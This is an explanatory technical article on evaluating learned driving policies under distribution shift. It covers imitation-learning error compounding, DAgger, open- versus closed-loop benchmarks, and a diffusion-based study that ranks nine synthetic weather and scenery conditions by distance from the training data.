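# Testing driving policies inside and outside their training conditions

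## What counts as inside or outside the training data

A learned driving policy is a program that turns readings from a car's sensors into steering, throttle and braking, or into a path for the car to follow. It learns its behaviour from recorded examples of driving, whereas older systems relied on rules that engineers wrote by hand. Developers usually test a policy first on roads and in weather like those in the examples, and then in less similar conditions, such as another season, another city, darkness, or an obstacle that nobody recorded. Errors normally become more frequent as conditions become less like the examples. Knowing how much more frequent they become, and why, helps people judge whether a good test result will hold in other conditions.

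Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, ran four lane-keeping policies in a driving simulator and altered the camera images to show nine kinds of weather, season, time of day or scenery. One of the four, a network named Epoch, left its lane or hit something 25 times in the three conditions closest to its training images, 68 times in three moderately distant conditions, and 127 times in the three most distant ones. Each count adds up the results of three image-editing methods, with the same number of simulation steps per condition. The network and the shape of the road stayed the same throughout, and only the images changed.

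Conditions close to the training data are called in-distribution, and conditions far from it, or of a kind absent from it, are called out-of-distribution. Baresi and colleagues add a middle group, called in-between. They sorted their conditions by reconstruction error, which measures how badly a network trained to reproduce the training images reproduces a new one. Other researchers count how many features of the surroundings differ from the training set. Failures commonly increase as conditions move further from the training data, but not always. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) found that some of their policies did slightly better with three features changed at once than with two.

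### What a policy takes in, and how it learns

The simplest policies take one image from a front camera and return a steering angle. PilotNet, a 2016 network that steered a real car on roads, worked this way. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys what has come since. Inputs may now include several cameras, laser and radar measurements, the car's own speed, a map, a route command or a written instruction. Some recent policies, called vision-language-action models, build on a network pretrained on images and text. Many policies now output a planned path instead of pedal and steering commands. Engineers can check the path for collisions before a separate controller follows it.

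Most of these policies learn, at least in part, by behaviour cloning, which means copying recorded actions. A human or an expert program drives, and a recorder stores the sensor readings together with the action taken at each moment. The network then receives a stored reading and computes an action of its own. A formula called the loss measures how far that action lies from the recorded one, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the loss smaller. This repeats over the whole set of recordings, many times. Mallak and Maalouf, whose policies map an image to steering and throttle, write their loss as

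$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_\theta\,\mathrm{MSE}(\theta,\hat\theta) + \lambda_g\,\mathrm{MSE}(g,\hat g)$$

Here $\theta$ and $g$ are the recorded steering angle and throttle, and $\hat\theta$ and $\hat g$ are the values the network computes. MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences over the examples, and the constants $\lambda_\theta$ and $\lambda_g$ set how much the steering and throttle errors count. The formula has no term for lanes, pedestrians or collisions, so the network's score depends only on how closely it matches the driver.

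A policy trained by copying a driver can make errors even on familiar roads. The same image of a junction may come before a left turn or a right turn, so later policies also receive a command for the direction. Guan and colleagues describe a subtler problem with expert programs in simulators, which often have access to the exact position of every vehicle, including vehicles hidden from the car's cameras. The expert may brake for a hidden vehicle, and a policy that receives only the image has no information about the cause. An expert program that drives very well can therefore be a poor teacher, and some errors in familiar conditions come from the teaching rather than from distance from the training data.

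### Four ways of leaving the training distribution

The training distribution is the range of situations in a policy's training data, together with how often each occurs. If the data contains a thousand hours of sunshine and one minute of fog, the fog has almost no influence on the trained policy. "Inside" and "outside" are therefore a matter of degree, and researchers choose where to draw the line between them.

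A domain shift is a difference between training conditions and those of testing or use. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that the literature has used "covariate shift", "distributional shift" and "domain shift" for the same thing. It helps to ask what has changed for the driver.

When a policy trained on daytime images drives the same bend at night, the images look different but the correct steering angle does not change. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use day and night as their example of covariate shift in the strict sense. The distribution $P(x)$ of sensor readings $x$ changes, but $P(y\mid x)$, the distribution of correct responses $y$ for a given reading, does not.

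The road layout may change, as when a policy trained on country roads is tested in a town with closely spaced junctions. There is still a right way through each junction, but the training recordings contain few or no examples of it. In practice, layout is hard to test by itself because towns also look different from countryside, so the images change too.

Other road users may behave differently from those in the training data. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) identifies such changes in logs of real road tests, including large vehicles cutting in and encounters with cars making U-turns. A lorry in the next lane may look the same in two cities but stay in its lane in one and push into the car's lane in the other. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) makes the same point about traffic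 signals, where identical snapshots of a junction can lead to very different traffic over the following minutes. The safe response to the snapshot then differs too.

Finally, the correct action may change while the image stays the same. A bend covered in a thin film of ice can look the same as when it is wet, but it requires earlier and gentler braking. This change in $P(y\mid x)$, which Hodge and colleagues call concept shift, differs in kind from nightfall. A policy that recognises the road perfectly will still brake wrongly if nothing in its input reveals the ice. Baresi and colleagues left snow out of their test conditions because lower friction might require a different steering angle, making it impossible to tell whether a failure came from the unfamiliar image or the changed physics.

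*A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) argues that recognising a shift is more important than determining its exact nature. That seems right for a car that has to decide whether to pull over, but readers of a test report need to know which kind of shift was tested. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) separate changes in what a system observes from changes in how its surroundings respond to its actions. They conclude that strong performance under one shift does not establish robustness under others. For example, passing every test with altered images does not show that a policy can drive on ice.

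Outside the laboratory, several conditions tend to change at once. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicle types, weather and road layout all differ from what its designers expected. A large shift does not guarantee a large loss of performance, however. The road-test study of cut-ins found that a detectable change in the mix of situations need not affect every performance measure equally.

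### The declared domain is something else

A driving system also has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers declare it fit to operate. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definition from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary. The definition covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. The term is usually abbreviated to ODD, which is easy to confuse with OOD, for out-of-distribution. Usage adds to the confusion. Baresi and colleagues, for instance, call each of their altered test conditions an ODD.

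The declared domain is a commitment about the conditions in which a policy will be used, written in words such as "motorway" or "light rain". The training distribution describes the recorded data, down to the pixels. A new camera model changes the pixels even though the declared domain stays the same.

Suppose a manufacturer declares a car fit for European main roads by day and night, but not in snow. It trained the policy on daytime recordings, and the recording crews happened to drive through a good deal of snow. All four combinations then occur:

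| | Well covered by the training data | Absent from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the declared domain** | A dry main road on a sunny afternoon | The same road at night |
| **Outside the declared domain** | A snow-covered main road by day | A Chinese traffic sign |

The Chinese sign comes from Hodge and colleagues, who use it as an example for a sign detector built for the European market. Night is the dangerous entry in the table because the manufacturer permits the trip but the training data does not cover it. Abrecht and colleagues give a smaller example of the same problem, in which a sign ordering drivers to stop has a design that was absent from the network's training data. In snow, by contrast, the policy may drive quite well, but nobody has promised that it will, and the driver should not switch it on.

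An out-of-distribution failure can have very different consequences for the manufacturer. If the car fails at night, the declaration was wrong. If it fails at the Chinese sign, the result may help show how the policy generalises, but it doesn't contradict the declaration. Including a sign in the training data also doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn it. Hodge and colleagues also describe a network that fails to learn a particular sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

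### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded sensor data and computes an action or a path. A program scores this output, but no car carries it out, so no collision can happen. The next image comes from the recording regardless of the policy's output. The traditional score is displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. It counts even a safe alternative, such as passing a parked van with a little more room, as an error.

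In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions move the car, on a road or in a simulator, and so determine what the sensors record next. Failures are events such as leaving the lane, hitting something, running a red light or getting stuck. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes, combines these into a driving score by multiplying the percentage of each route completed by a penalty for every infraction, for example 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but does both scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. A separate success rate counts only routes completed without any infraction. Mallak and Maalouf count a run as a success if the car gets through 200 simulation steps, less than seven seconds of driving at 30 steps per second, without an event that ends the run.

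Good open-loop results do not reliably carry over to closed-loop driving. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven policies and found no significant relation between displacement error, which measures distance from the human path, and driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that the policies closest to the human path always drove best. Recalculating the correlation from the seven pairs of results printed in the paper gives about −0.14, an even weaker relation. UniAD had the smallest displacement error but the second-worst driving score. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a small network matched the best open-loop results on a well-known data set using only the car's speed and acceleration, with no image of the road. Speed was a shortcut, a cue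 that goes with the right action in the data without being the reason for it.

Some open-loop scores are better. NAVSIM takes a four-second planned path and checks it for collisions, for staying on the drivable surface and for progress, among other things, while the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. Across eight policies, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score, but eight is a small sample, and the results come from several papers whose set-ups may differ. Whoever designs a score partly chooses what counts as a failure, which may explain one of the exceptions. SafeDrive, a cautious policy, came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive, and Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly.

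Most closed-loop tests take place in a driving simulator because testers cannot stage hundreds of collisions with real cars. The simulator supplies the road, the physics of the car, the other road users and the artificial camera images. Many times per simulated second, it sends an image to the policy, receives steering and throttle in return, moves the car and produces the next image. It also records each collision or departure from the lane. Some simulators draw their scenes with a game engine. VISTA, which Mallak and Maalouf used, re-projects recordings of real roads to match the car's new position. *DriveE2E* (2025) is a compromise between the two types of test, in which the camera images respond to the policy's driving but the other vehicles follow recorded tracks and cannot react to it. Simulated traffic can also make route completion a misleading measure of a policy's performance. In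 one trial by Baresi and colleagues, with unaltered images, a policy completed as little as 13.2% of its route because other simulated cars had blocked the junctions.

### Why familiar conditions go better

Training lowers the average error over the training distribution. A test elsewhere measures an average over a different distribution. In symbols:

$$R_{\text{train}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{train}}}\big[\ell(\pi(x),y)\big] \qquad R_{\text{test}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{test}}}\big[\ell(\pi(x),y)\big]$$

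The policy is $\pi$, $x$ is a sensor reading, and $\pi(x)$ is the action that the policy computes from it. The correct action is $y$, which in behaviour cloning is the recorded one. The loss $\ell$ measures the difference between the two actions, for instance as the squared difference in steering angle. $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{test}}$ are the distributions of situations in training and in the test. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the expected value, an average that weights each situation by its probability under the distribution written beside it. $R_{\text{train}}$ and $R_{\text{test}}$ are the expected losses of the same policy under the two distributions. Developers cannot compute $R_{\text{train}}$ exactly, so they minimise the average loss over the examples they have, which is called empirical risk minimisation.

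The mixture alone can move the result. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester with the numbers reversed gets 86%. The program is the same in both tests. For a driving policy, put day and night in place of cats and dogs:

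$$R(\pi)=P(\text{day})\,R_{\text{day}}(\pi)+P(\text{night})\,R_{\text{night}}(\pi)$$

where $P(\text{day})$ and $P(\text{night})$ are the shares of the two conditions and $R_{\text{day}}$ and $R_{\text{night}}$ the average losses within them. If the training data holds no night driving, $P(\text{night})$ is zero and the second term vanishes from the quantity that training reduces. $R_{\text{night}}$ can then take any value at all without affecting the training score.

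In practice, $R_{\text{night}}$ is rarely arbitrary, because the same network computes the actions by day and at night, and a lane marking under headlights still resembles one in daylight. Such resemblances allow daytime training to constrain behaviour at night, but how well they do so depends on factors the training loss does not measure, such as the network's architecture. Mallak and Maalouf trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer (two common designs for processing images) on the same daytime recordings of dry country roads in summer. Both succeeded in 100% of test runs in those conditions, but across the changed conditions the convolutional network averaged 40.4% and the transformer 57.2%.

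The formula needs two qualifications. First, a small expected loss does not guarantee safe driving, even under $P_{\text{train}}$. As Abrecht and colleagues point out, standard loss functions weight every example equally, so the half-second before a collision counts no more than a half-second on an empty, straight road. Second, in a closed-loop test, $P_{\text{test}}$ depends partly on $\pi$. A small steering error moves the car, so the next image comes from a slightly different place on the road, and the policy must compute its next action from that image.

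## How small steering errors carry a car into unfamiliar states

A human driver who keeps to the middle of the lane leaves almost no recordings of a car half a metre off centre, so a policy that copies this driver learns little about what to do there. If a small steering error takes the car to that position, the policy's next action is likely to be worse than its last, and the car drifts to positions that the recordings cover even less. The policy can therefore leave its training distribution through its own actions, even when the road, weather and traffic are the same as in training.

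Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem in 1989 with ALVINN, a small network that steered a research vehicle from camera images. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, lists synthetic training data among his remedies. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how fast such errors can accumulate in the worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) followed up with *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, which proposed the best-known remedy and tested it on a racing game.

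### The racing-game experiment

Ross and colleagues tested a steering policy in the game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so a kart that leaves it falls off. They counted falls per lap. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and the policy only had to steer, five times a second. The policy was a linear formula that multiplied the colour values of a screen image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, by learned weights and added them up to give a joystick position. A human player supplied the correct positions for training, and one lap gave about 1,000 examples.

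They trained the formula in three ways. Plain copying used only images from the human's own laps, and adding more laps did not help. The textbook chapter gives the result as three to four falls per lap. SMILe, a method from the 2010 paper that gradually hands control from the human to a random mixture of learned policies, still had about two falls per lap after 20 rounds of training. With the new method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

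The track and the game were the same throughout, and only the source of the training images differed. The human's laps were all much alike and contained few examples of getting back to the middle. The textbook chapter rules out the explanation that a linear formula was too crude for the task, since DAgger succeeded with the same kind of formula. It also rules out memorisation, since errors on images kept back from training were close to the errors on the training images.

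The evidence comes from one track, and the game put the kart back in the centre after every fall, which cut each chain of errors short. A second game, Super Mario Bros., had no such reset. The expert program always jumped well before an obstacle, so the policy that copied it had no examples of standing right against one and often got stuck there.

### Where the square comes from

Let $e$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the steps of the expert's own drives. Let $T$, the horizon, be the number of steps in a drive. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean being off the road. Assume the worst case, in which the car never recovers after its first mistake and every remaining step has a cost of 1.

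Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so the car is still in states that the expert visits and the rate $e$ still applies. Over $T$ steps, the chance of at least one mistake is therefore at most $eT$. A mistake can add at most $T$ to the cost of the drive. Multiplying the two gives the bound

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+eT\cdot T=J(\pi^*)+eT^2$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost when the policy drives and $J(\pi^*)$ the expected total cost when the expert drives.

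If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expected damage is about half as large. A mistake at step 1 spoils $T$ steps, a mistake at step 2 spoils $T-1$, and so on. Lecture slides from CMU, the university where Ross and Bagnell worked, add these up:

$$e\,\big(T+(T-1)+\dots+1\big)=e\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

The full $eT^2$ applies when the mistakes cluster at the start of the drive. Ross and colleagues point to constructed problems in which a policy incurs a cost of that order, so no tighter bound holds for every problem.

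With $e=0.0001$ and $T=1{,}000$, roughly one lap of the racing game, the policy would make 0.1 mistakes per lap on average if each mistake spoiled only its own step. The quadratic bound is 100. With no recovery and evenly spread mistakes, the average is about 50 bad steps per lap. That average combines about nine laps in ten with no mistakes and one in which the kart goes wrong and stays wrong for about 500 steps. In an open-loop test on the expert's laps, the same policy would score 99.99% agreement.

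Assuming that a car never recovers from a mistake is extreme, so Ross and colleagues define $u$, the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could always bring the car back within ten steps, $u$ would be about 10. Similarly, according to the textbook chapter, $T$ is best understood as the length of time over which a mistake can still have effects, which may be much shorter than the drive.

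### How DAgger works

A small $u$ doesn't rescue a policy that only copies, because the expert's ability to recover is of no use if the policy has not learned it. DAgger collects examples of recovery in the places where the policy needs them:

1. The expert drives, and a recorder stores each state with the expert's action. A first policy learns from this data set.
2. The policy drives. In every state it reaches, the expert gives the action that he or she would have taken. The recorder stores this action, but the car does not carry it out.
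3. The new examples join the old ones, and a new policy learns from the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a chosen number of rounds. The developer then keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

In early rounds, the expert can drive for a random share of the steps, because a poor policy may spend its time in states that a better one would never visit.

The linear bound rests on measuring the error in a different place. Let $e'$ be the rate at which a policy disagrees with the expert in the states that the policy itself reaches. Imagine a drive in which the policy controls the first few steps and the expert controls the rest. Giving the policy one more step adds cost only if its action there differs from the expert's, which happens with average probability $e'$, and the added cost is then at most $u$. It takes $T$ such changes to get from a drive by the expert to a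 drive by the policy, so

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,e'$$

DAgger still has to produce a policy with a small $e'$. For this, Ross and colleagues use a result from online learning, the study of algorithms that update after each new batch of data. Each policy's loss is measured on the states that arise while it is driving. Over many rounds, the average of these losses approaches the loss of the single policy that best fits all those states. At least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average. If the best-fitting policy has an error of 0.0001 and $u$ is 10, the bound on the extra cost over 1,000 steps is about 1 plus a constant, compared with 100 for plain copying.

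The proof requires a loss function with a particular bowl-like shape (strong convexity), a condition that linear models can meet but deep networks generally do not. It also requires that some policy fit all the collected states well, and that the number of rounds grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. Fewer rounds can be enough in practice, as 15 were for laps of about 1,000 steps. If $u$ is as large as $T$, as it would be when one wrong action causes an irreversible crash, the bound is quadratic again.

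Step 2 is better suited to a simulator than a public road because it lets an unfinished policy drive. *SimScale* (2026) applies a similar idea to modern policies. It simulates drifted states from existing recordings and uses programs called pseudo-experts to supply the actions. The section on unfamiliar obstacles covers RoG-DAgger, a recent method in the same family.

### Does copying always carry this penalty?

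Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic bound makes behaviour cloning look worse than it is. Ross and Bagnell keep the error rate per step fixed as the drive gets longer, whereas Foster and colleagues fix the number of recorded drives, $n$. A longer drive then also supplies more training examples and more chances to detect that a bad policy differs from the expert.

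The argument is easiest to follow with a finite list of $|\Pi|$ candidate policies that includes the expert, who always acts the same way in the same state. Suppose that one candidate would depart from the expert somewhere in a fraction $\delta$ of all drives. The chance that $n$ recorded drives contain no sign of this is $(1-\delta)^n$, which is tiny once $n\delta$ is large. With high probability, then, the only candidates that survive training are those with $\delta$ no larger than about $\log|\Pi|/n$, whatever the length of the drive. Even if any departure ruins the entire drive, at a cost of $T$, the expected extra cost is at most about

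$$T\cdot\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

This bound grows linearly with $T$, as DAgger's does, but does not require an expert to correct the policy while it drives. The general proof covers training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability.

The result requires one network to compute the actions at every step, as is normal for driving policies. With a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth returns. It can also return if the expert acts partly at random, although a condition on recovery can remove it. The hardest condition to meet on a road is that the expert must be among the candidate policies. An expert program that brakes for vehicles hidden from the cameras violates this condition. The racing game probably violated it too, because a linear formula cannot match a human player exactly. This mismatch may be part of the reason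 more laps didn't help.

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and BeamRider, an Atari game. With total reward scaled to be comparable, the copying policy did no worse relative to the expert as the task got longer. They still accept that copying is probably unstable in some real applications and that interactive methods probably help there. They think the assumptions in existing theory are too coarse to explain when this happens.

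Because steering is continuous, counting how often the policy disagrees with the human is no longer useful. If the human steers by 2.00 degrees and the policy by 2.01, the actions differ but the car is fine. Evaluation has to measure the size of the difference instead. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the earlier guarantees do not carry over, because those guarantees rely on matching the expert's action probabilities more closely than is feasible when a deterministic policy chooses from a continuous range.

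A simple model of a car's distance from the expert's path illustrates what can go wrong. Let $d_t$ be the offset at step $t$, let each step add a fresh error $c$, and let the car and policy together multiply the existing offset by $a$:

$$d_{t+1}=a\,d_t+c$$

With $c$ at one centimetre and $a=0.9$, the offset never exceeds ten centimetres, however long the drive. With $a=1.05$, the formula gives about 26 metres after 100 steps, and the car would have left the road well before then. This growth is exponential, so it eventually exceeds any quadratic growth.

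Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small errors can grow even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves and the expert is smooth and predictable. Their proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own physics and its own expert. The recordings do not show which world the policy is in, and steering that is stable in one is unstable in the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well therefore amplifies errors in at least one of the worlds.

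They also simulated a system built to be hard in this way. Ordinary behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates its action by gradually refining random noise, did better, and carrying out four or eight actions before computing new ones helped further. Yet applying no control eventually beat every learned policy, because the system settles down if left alone. Recordings with enough variation around the expert's path can also keep errors from growing, even for ordinary behaviour cloning.

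These results are compatible with those of Foster and colleagues. Walker2d also has continuous actions, but copying did not get worse there with time, so errors grow exponentially in some systems and not in others. Developers have to measure whether they do for a particular car and policy. An open-loop test cannot measure this because $d_t$ never changes in response to the policy.

### What a change in the images adds

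The feedback loop also matters when the images change. Suppose that darkness raises $e$ from 0.0001 to 0.001 over the same 1,000 steps. If every mistake affected only its own step, the expected number of bad steps would rise from 0.1 to 1. If the car never recovered from a mistake, the share of drives that go wrong would rise from about 10% to 63%, and the expected number of bad steps from 48 to 368. (The figure of about 50 above ignores that only the first mistake counts.) The tenfold rise in the error rate would then add about 320 bad steps to the average drive, instead of 0.9.

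Darkness may also make recovery harder. A policy trained by day may have learned how to return from the edge of the lane from only a few daytime recordings, and may fail to recognise the same view at night. A closed-loop comparison between day and night measures the combined effect of darkness on the whole drive, but it can't show how much worse each steering decision became.

### Measuring the gap today

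In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of unfamiliar images from the effects of closed-loop driving. The BridgeSim simulation platform runs the same policies in open and closed loop, with the same camera layout. Its open-loop mode scores the policy's plan at every frame.

To test the effect of unfamiliar images, Zhao and colleagues changed only the source of the images and kept the car on the recorded path, so that drift could not add to the error. The policy's plans moved much further from the expert's path, but correcting the network's internal representation of the scene recovered much of the lost accuracy. In the closed-loop tests, as the simulated drive grew longer than a single planned path, the gap between open-loop and closed-loop scores widened sharply and the correlation between them fell. They conclude that the problem of unfamiliar images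 can largely be corrected and that the main cause is a mismatch of objectives. Training rewards a good complete path from a recorded position, whereas a moving car follows only the first part of each path before the policy plans again from the car's new position.

The following results come from eight-second-scale planning tasks made harder by other vehicles that respond to the car:

| Policy | Average frame score | Route completed | Driving score | Driving score with corrections |
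|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 73.0 | 59.9% | 45.3 | 62.7 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 65.4 | 45.9% | 31.9 | 54.0 |
| RAP | 76.9 | 77.2% | 60.0 | 79.1 |

The frame score rates safety and driving quality at each moment, and the driving score combines it with the share of the route completed. DiffusionDrive's plans looked tolerable at most moments, yet the car covered only three-fifths of its route. When Zhao and colleagues made the other vehicles deliberately dangerous, DiffusionDrive's driving score fell from 45.3 to 38.7. The corrections in the last column adjust the policy's representation of the images, choose again among its candidate paths, and keep the car on its previous path unless a new one scores higher, all without changing the original policy's training. Keeping to a path resembles the multi-step actions that helped in Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation.

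"Objective mismatch" includes several effects, such as accumulated drift and the reactions of other traffic, which the experiment does not measure separately. A longer drive also gives a policy more chances to fail, even if its errors never compound, so a score that falls with time is weak evidence of accumulation by itself. The widening gap between the two modes is better evidence. All three policies in the table were also trained on NAVSIM's real camera images but tested on simulated ones, so their uncorrected scores include some visual shift.

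*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes Codevilla and colleagues' study of 45 models and warns that good open-loop performance need not lead to good driving. Open-loop and closed-loop results can be much more closely related among similar policies. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* cites work by a team at Waymo, the robotaxi company, which found that open-loop loss and closed-loop failures follow a power law within one family of network designs as data and computing power increase. This relation does not hold between families.

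Current benchmarks differ in how much drift they allow. As *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, the first version of NAVSIM lets a policy plan only once, so it never has to deal with the consequences of its own error. The second version adds another stage, with artificial images that depend on what the policy did in the first. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* presents this approach as a compromise, in which a program generates images before the test begins, showing positions the car might reach. Bench2Drive runs the full loop, so a car that drifts has to recover on its own.

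## Nine synthetic driving conditions ranked by distance from the training data

Baresi and colleagues wanted to change the images a driving policy receives without changing the track it drives on. They used the Udacity simulator, in which a car laps a closed track, and placed an image generator between the car's camera and the policy. The generator redraws each camera image, for instance as a desert or a night scene. The simulator still computes the car's motion and any collisions, so a policy that leaves its lane while receiving desert images has left the lane on the simulated track.

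The correct steering stays the same only if the redrawn image shows the same road. If the generator bends a straight road to the left, a policy that steers left is responding correctly to the image, but the simulator records a failure. Much of the study's design is meant to prevent this.

### Three ways of redrawing the scene

All three techniques use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. They differ in how closely they preserve the road's layout.

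For instruction-editing, Baresi and colleagues used InstructPix2Pix, a model that takes the whole camera image and a command such as "change season to autumn". It can alter any part of the image, including the road. Two settings balance the command against the original image. Too much weight on the command may change the road's shape, while too much on the original leaves the season almost unchanged.

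Inpainting replaces only the scenery around the road. The simulator supplies a mask marking every road pixel, and Stable Diffusion repaints everything else, so the road's shape and markings don't change. The result can look pasted together, for example when sunlit asphalt runs through a night scene.

Inpainting with refinement adds noise to the inpainted image and then removes it with another model, ControlNet, so that the road and the scenery match better. An edge map, a line drawing that software extracts from the original camera image, helps keep the outlines in place. This step changes the road's pixels and can shift its shape. People who rated the images for realism ranked refinement first and instruction-editing last.

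### Checking that the road stayed the same

To catch altered roads, a segmentation network labels every pixel of the original and the redrawn image as road or background. A similarity score then measures how closely the two resulting masks match, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. The check discards any redrawn image that scores below 0.9. In two examples from Baresi and colleagues, a faithful redrawing scores 0.983, and one in which a straight road turns left scores 0.732. They chose the threshold after sorting 150 simulator images by hand into straight roads, left turns and right turns, and comparing the scores within and between these groups.

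As one would expect, the check rejected the most images from instruction-editing (about 48%), followed by refinement (12%) and inpainting (less than 1%).

Baresi and colleagues also compared the check with human judgement. They showed people 108 pairs of original and redrawn images, half of which the check had accepted, and asked whether the road had the same shape and turned the same way. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on an answer for 87 of the pairs:

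| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| **Check accepted the image** | 48 | 3 |
| **Check rejected the image** | 16 | 20 |

The study reports these errors as 3% invalid images accepted and 18% valid images rejected, but both figures are percentages of all 87 pairs. About 6% of the 51 images the check accepted showed a different road, and it rejected a quarter of the 64 images in which people saw the same road. Rejecting a valid image only takes more time, since the generator can try again, but accepting an invalid one can produce a failure that is not the policy's fault. The table also leaves out the 21 pairs on which people could not agree, which were presumably the hardest.

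The check can also miss changes to lane lines, which a lane-keeping policy may well depend on. The lines lie inside the road area, so a redrawing that erased or moved them could leave the mask unchanged. The people in the study judged shape and direction, so their answers don't show whether the lines were preserved either. Inpainting protects the lines, but instruction-editing and refinement can alter them.

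### A faster generator for the drives

The diffusion models needed between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per image. Baresi and colleagues had set up the simulator to pause for each image, so the delay would have lengthened the tests without invalidating them. The more serious problem was that a diffusion model can generate quite different images for two successive camera frames. The trees in a forest could change position at every step, for example, which would not happen on a real drive.

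They therefore used the diffusion models only to produce training examples for a smaller network, a CycleGAN, which learns to translate images from one style into another. They trained 27 of these networks, one for each combination of nine conditions and three techniques, on 2,000 pairs of images each. A CycleGAN redraws an image in 12.3 milliseconds. With DAVE-2, one of the four policies, a run of 2,000 steps took 16.0 minutes, compared with 15.7 without redrawing, an increase of less than 2%. With the diffusion models, the same run took between 53 and 77 minutes. The CycleGAN's increase was small partly because each step already took about 470 milliseconds without redrawing, mostly for communication and record-keeping.

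The replacement affects how to interpret the results because a CycleGAN redraws the whole image, including the road that the inpainting technique leaves untouched. The smaller network has only learned to imitate that road. The mask check runs again during the drive and should catch a road that changes shape, but it could miss a faded lane line.

### How the conditions were sorted

Baresi and colleagues began with 52 conditions covering weather, seasons, times of day, landscapes, cities and countries. They had already removed snow and rain because these affect grip. They kept "winter", which is slightly inconsistent if the generator produces snow-covered roads for it. However, the simulated grip never changed, so the same steering would still have kept the car in its lane.

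They measured the reconstruction error with a variational autoencoder, or VAE, trained on the same images as the policies. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. The variational kind also learns a probability distribution over the compressed lists. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used the same idea in an earlier study and defined the reconstruction error as the mean squared difference between pixels:

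$$d(x,x')=\frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\big(x_{c,i,j}-x'_{c,i,j}\big)^2$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the rebuilt one, $W$ and $H$ are the width and height in pixels, and $C$ is the number of colour channels, usually three.

For every condition and technique, Baresi and colleagues generated 2,000 images and measured the error. They sorted the conditions from lowest to highest error and divided the list into three groups. From each group they then chose three conditions that had landed there under all three techniques:

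| Group | Conditions |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | Sunny, summer, afternoon |
| In-between | Autumn, desert, winter |
| Out-of-distribution | Dust storm, forest, night |

Because the techniques agree, the ranking is less likely to be a quirk of one generator. But the selection dropped any condition on which they disagreed, so the nine are probably a tidier set than the 52 they came from.

A desert replaces the scenery completely, yet it ranks closer to the training images than a forest does. One possible reason is that a VAE compresses each image into a short list of numbers, which can't record fine detail such as thousands of leaves. A forest could therefore have a high error even if the training images contained plenty of trees. Detail can't be the whole explanation, because a dust storm has very little of it and also ranks as distant.

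### The same label at different distances

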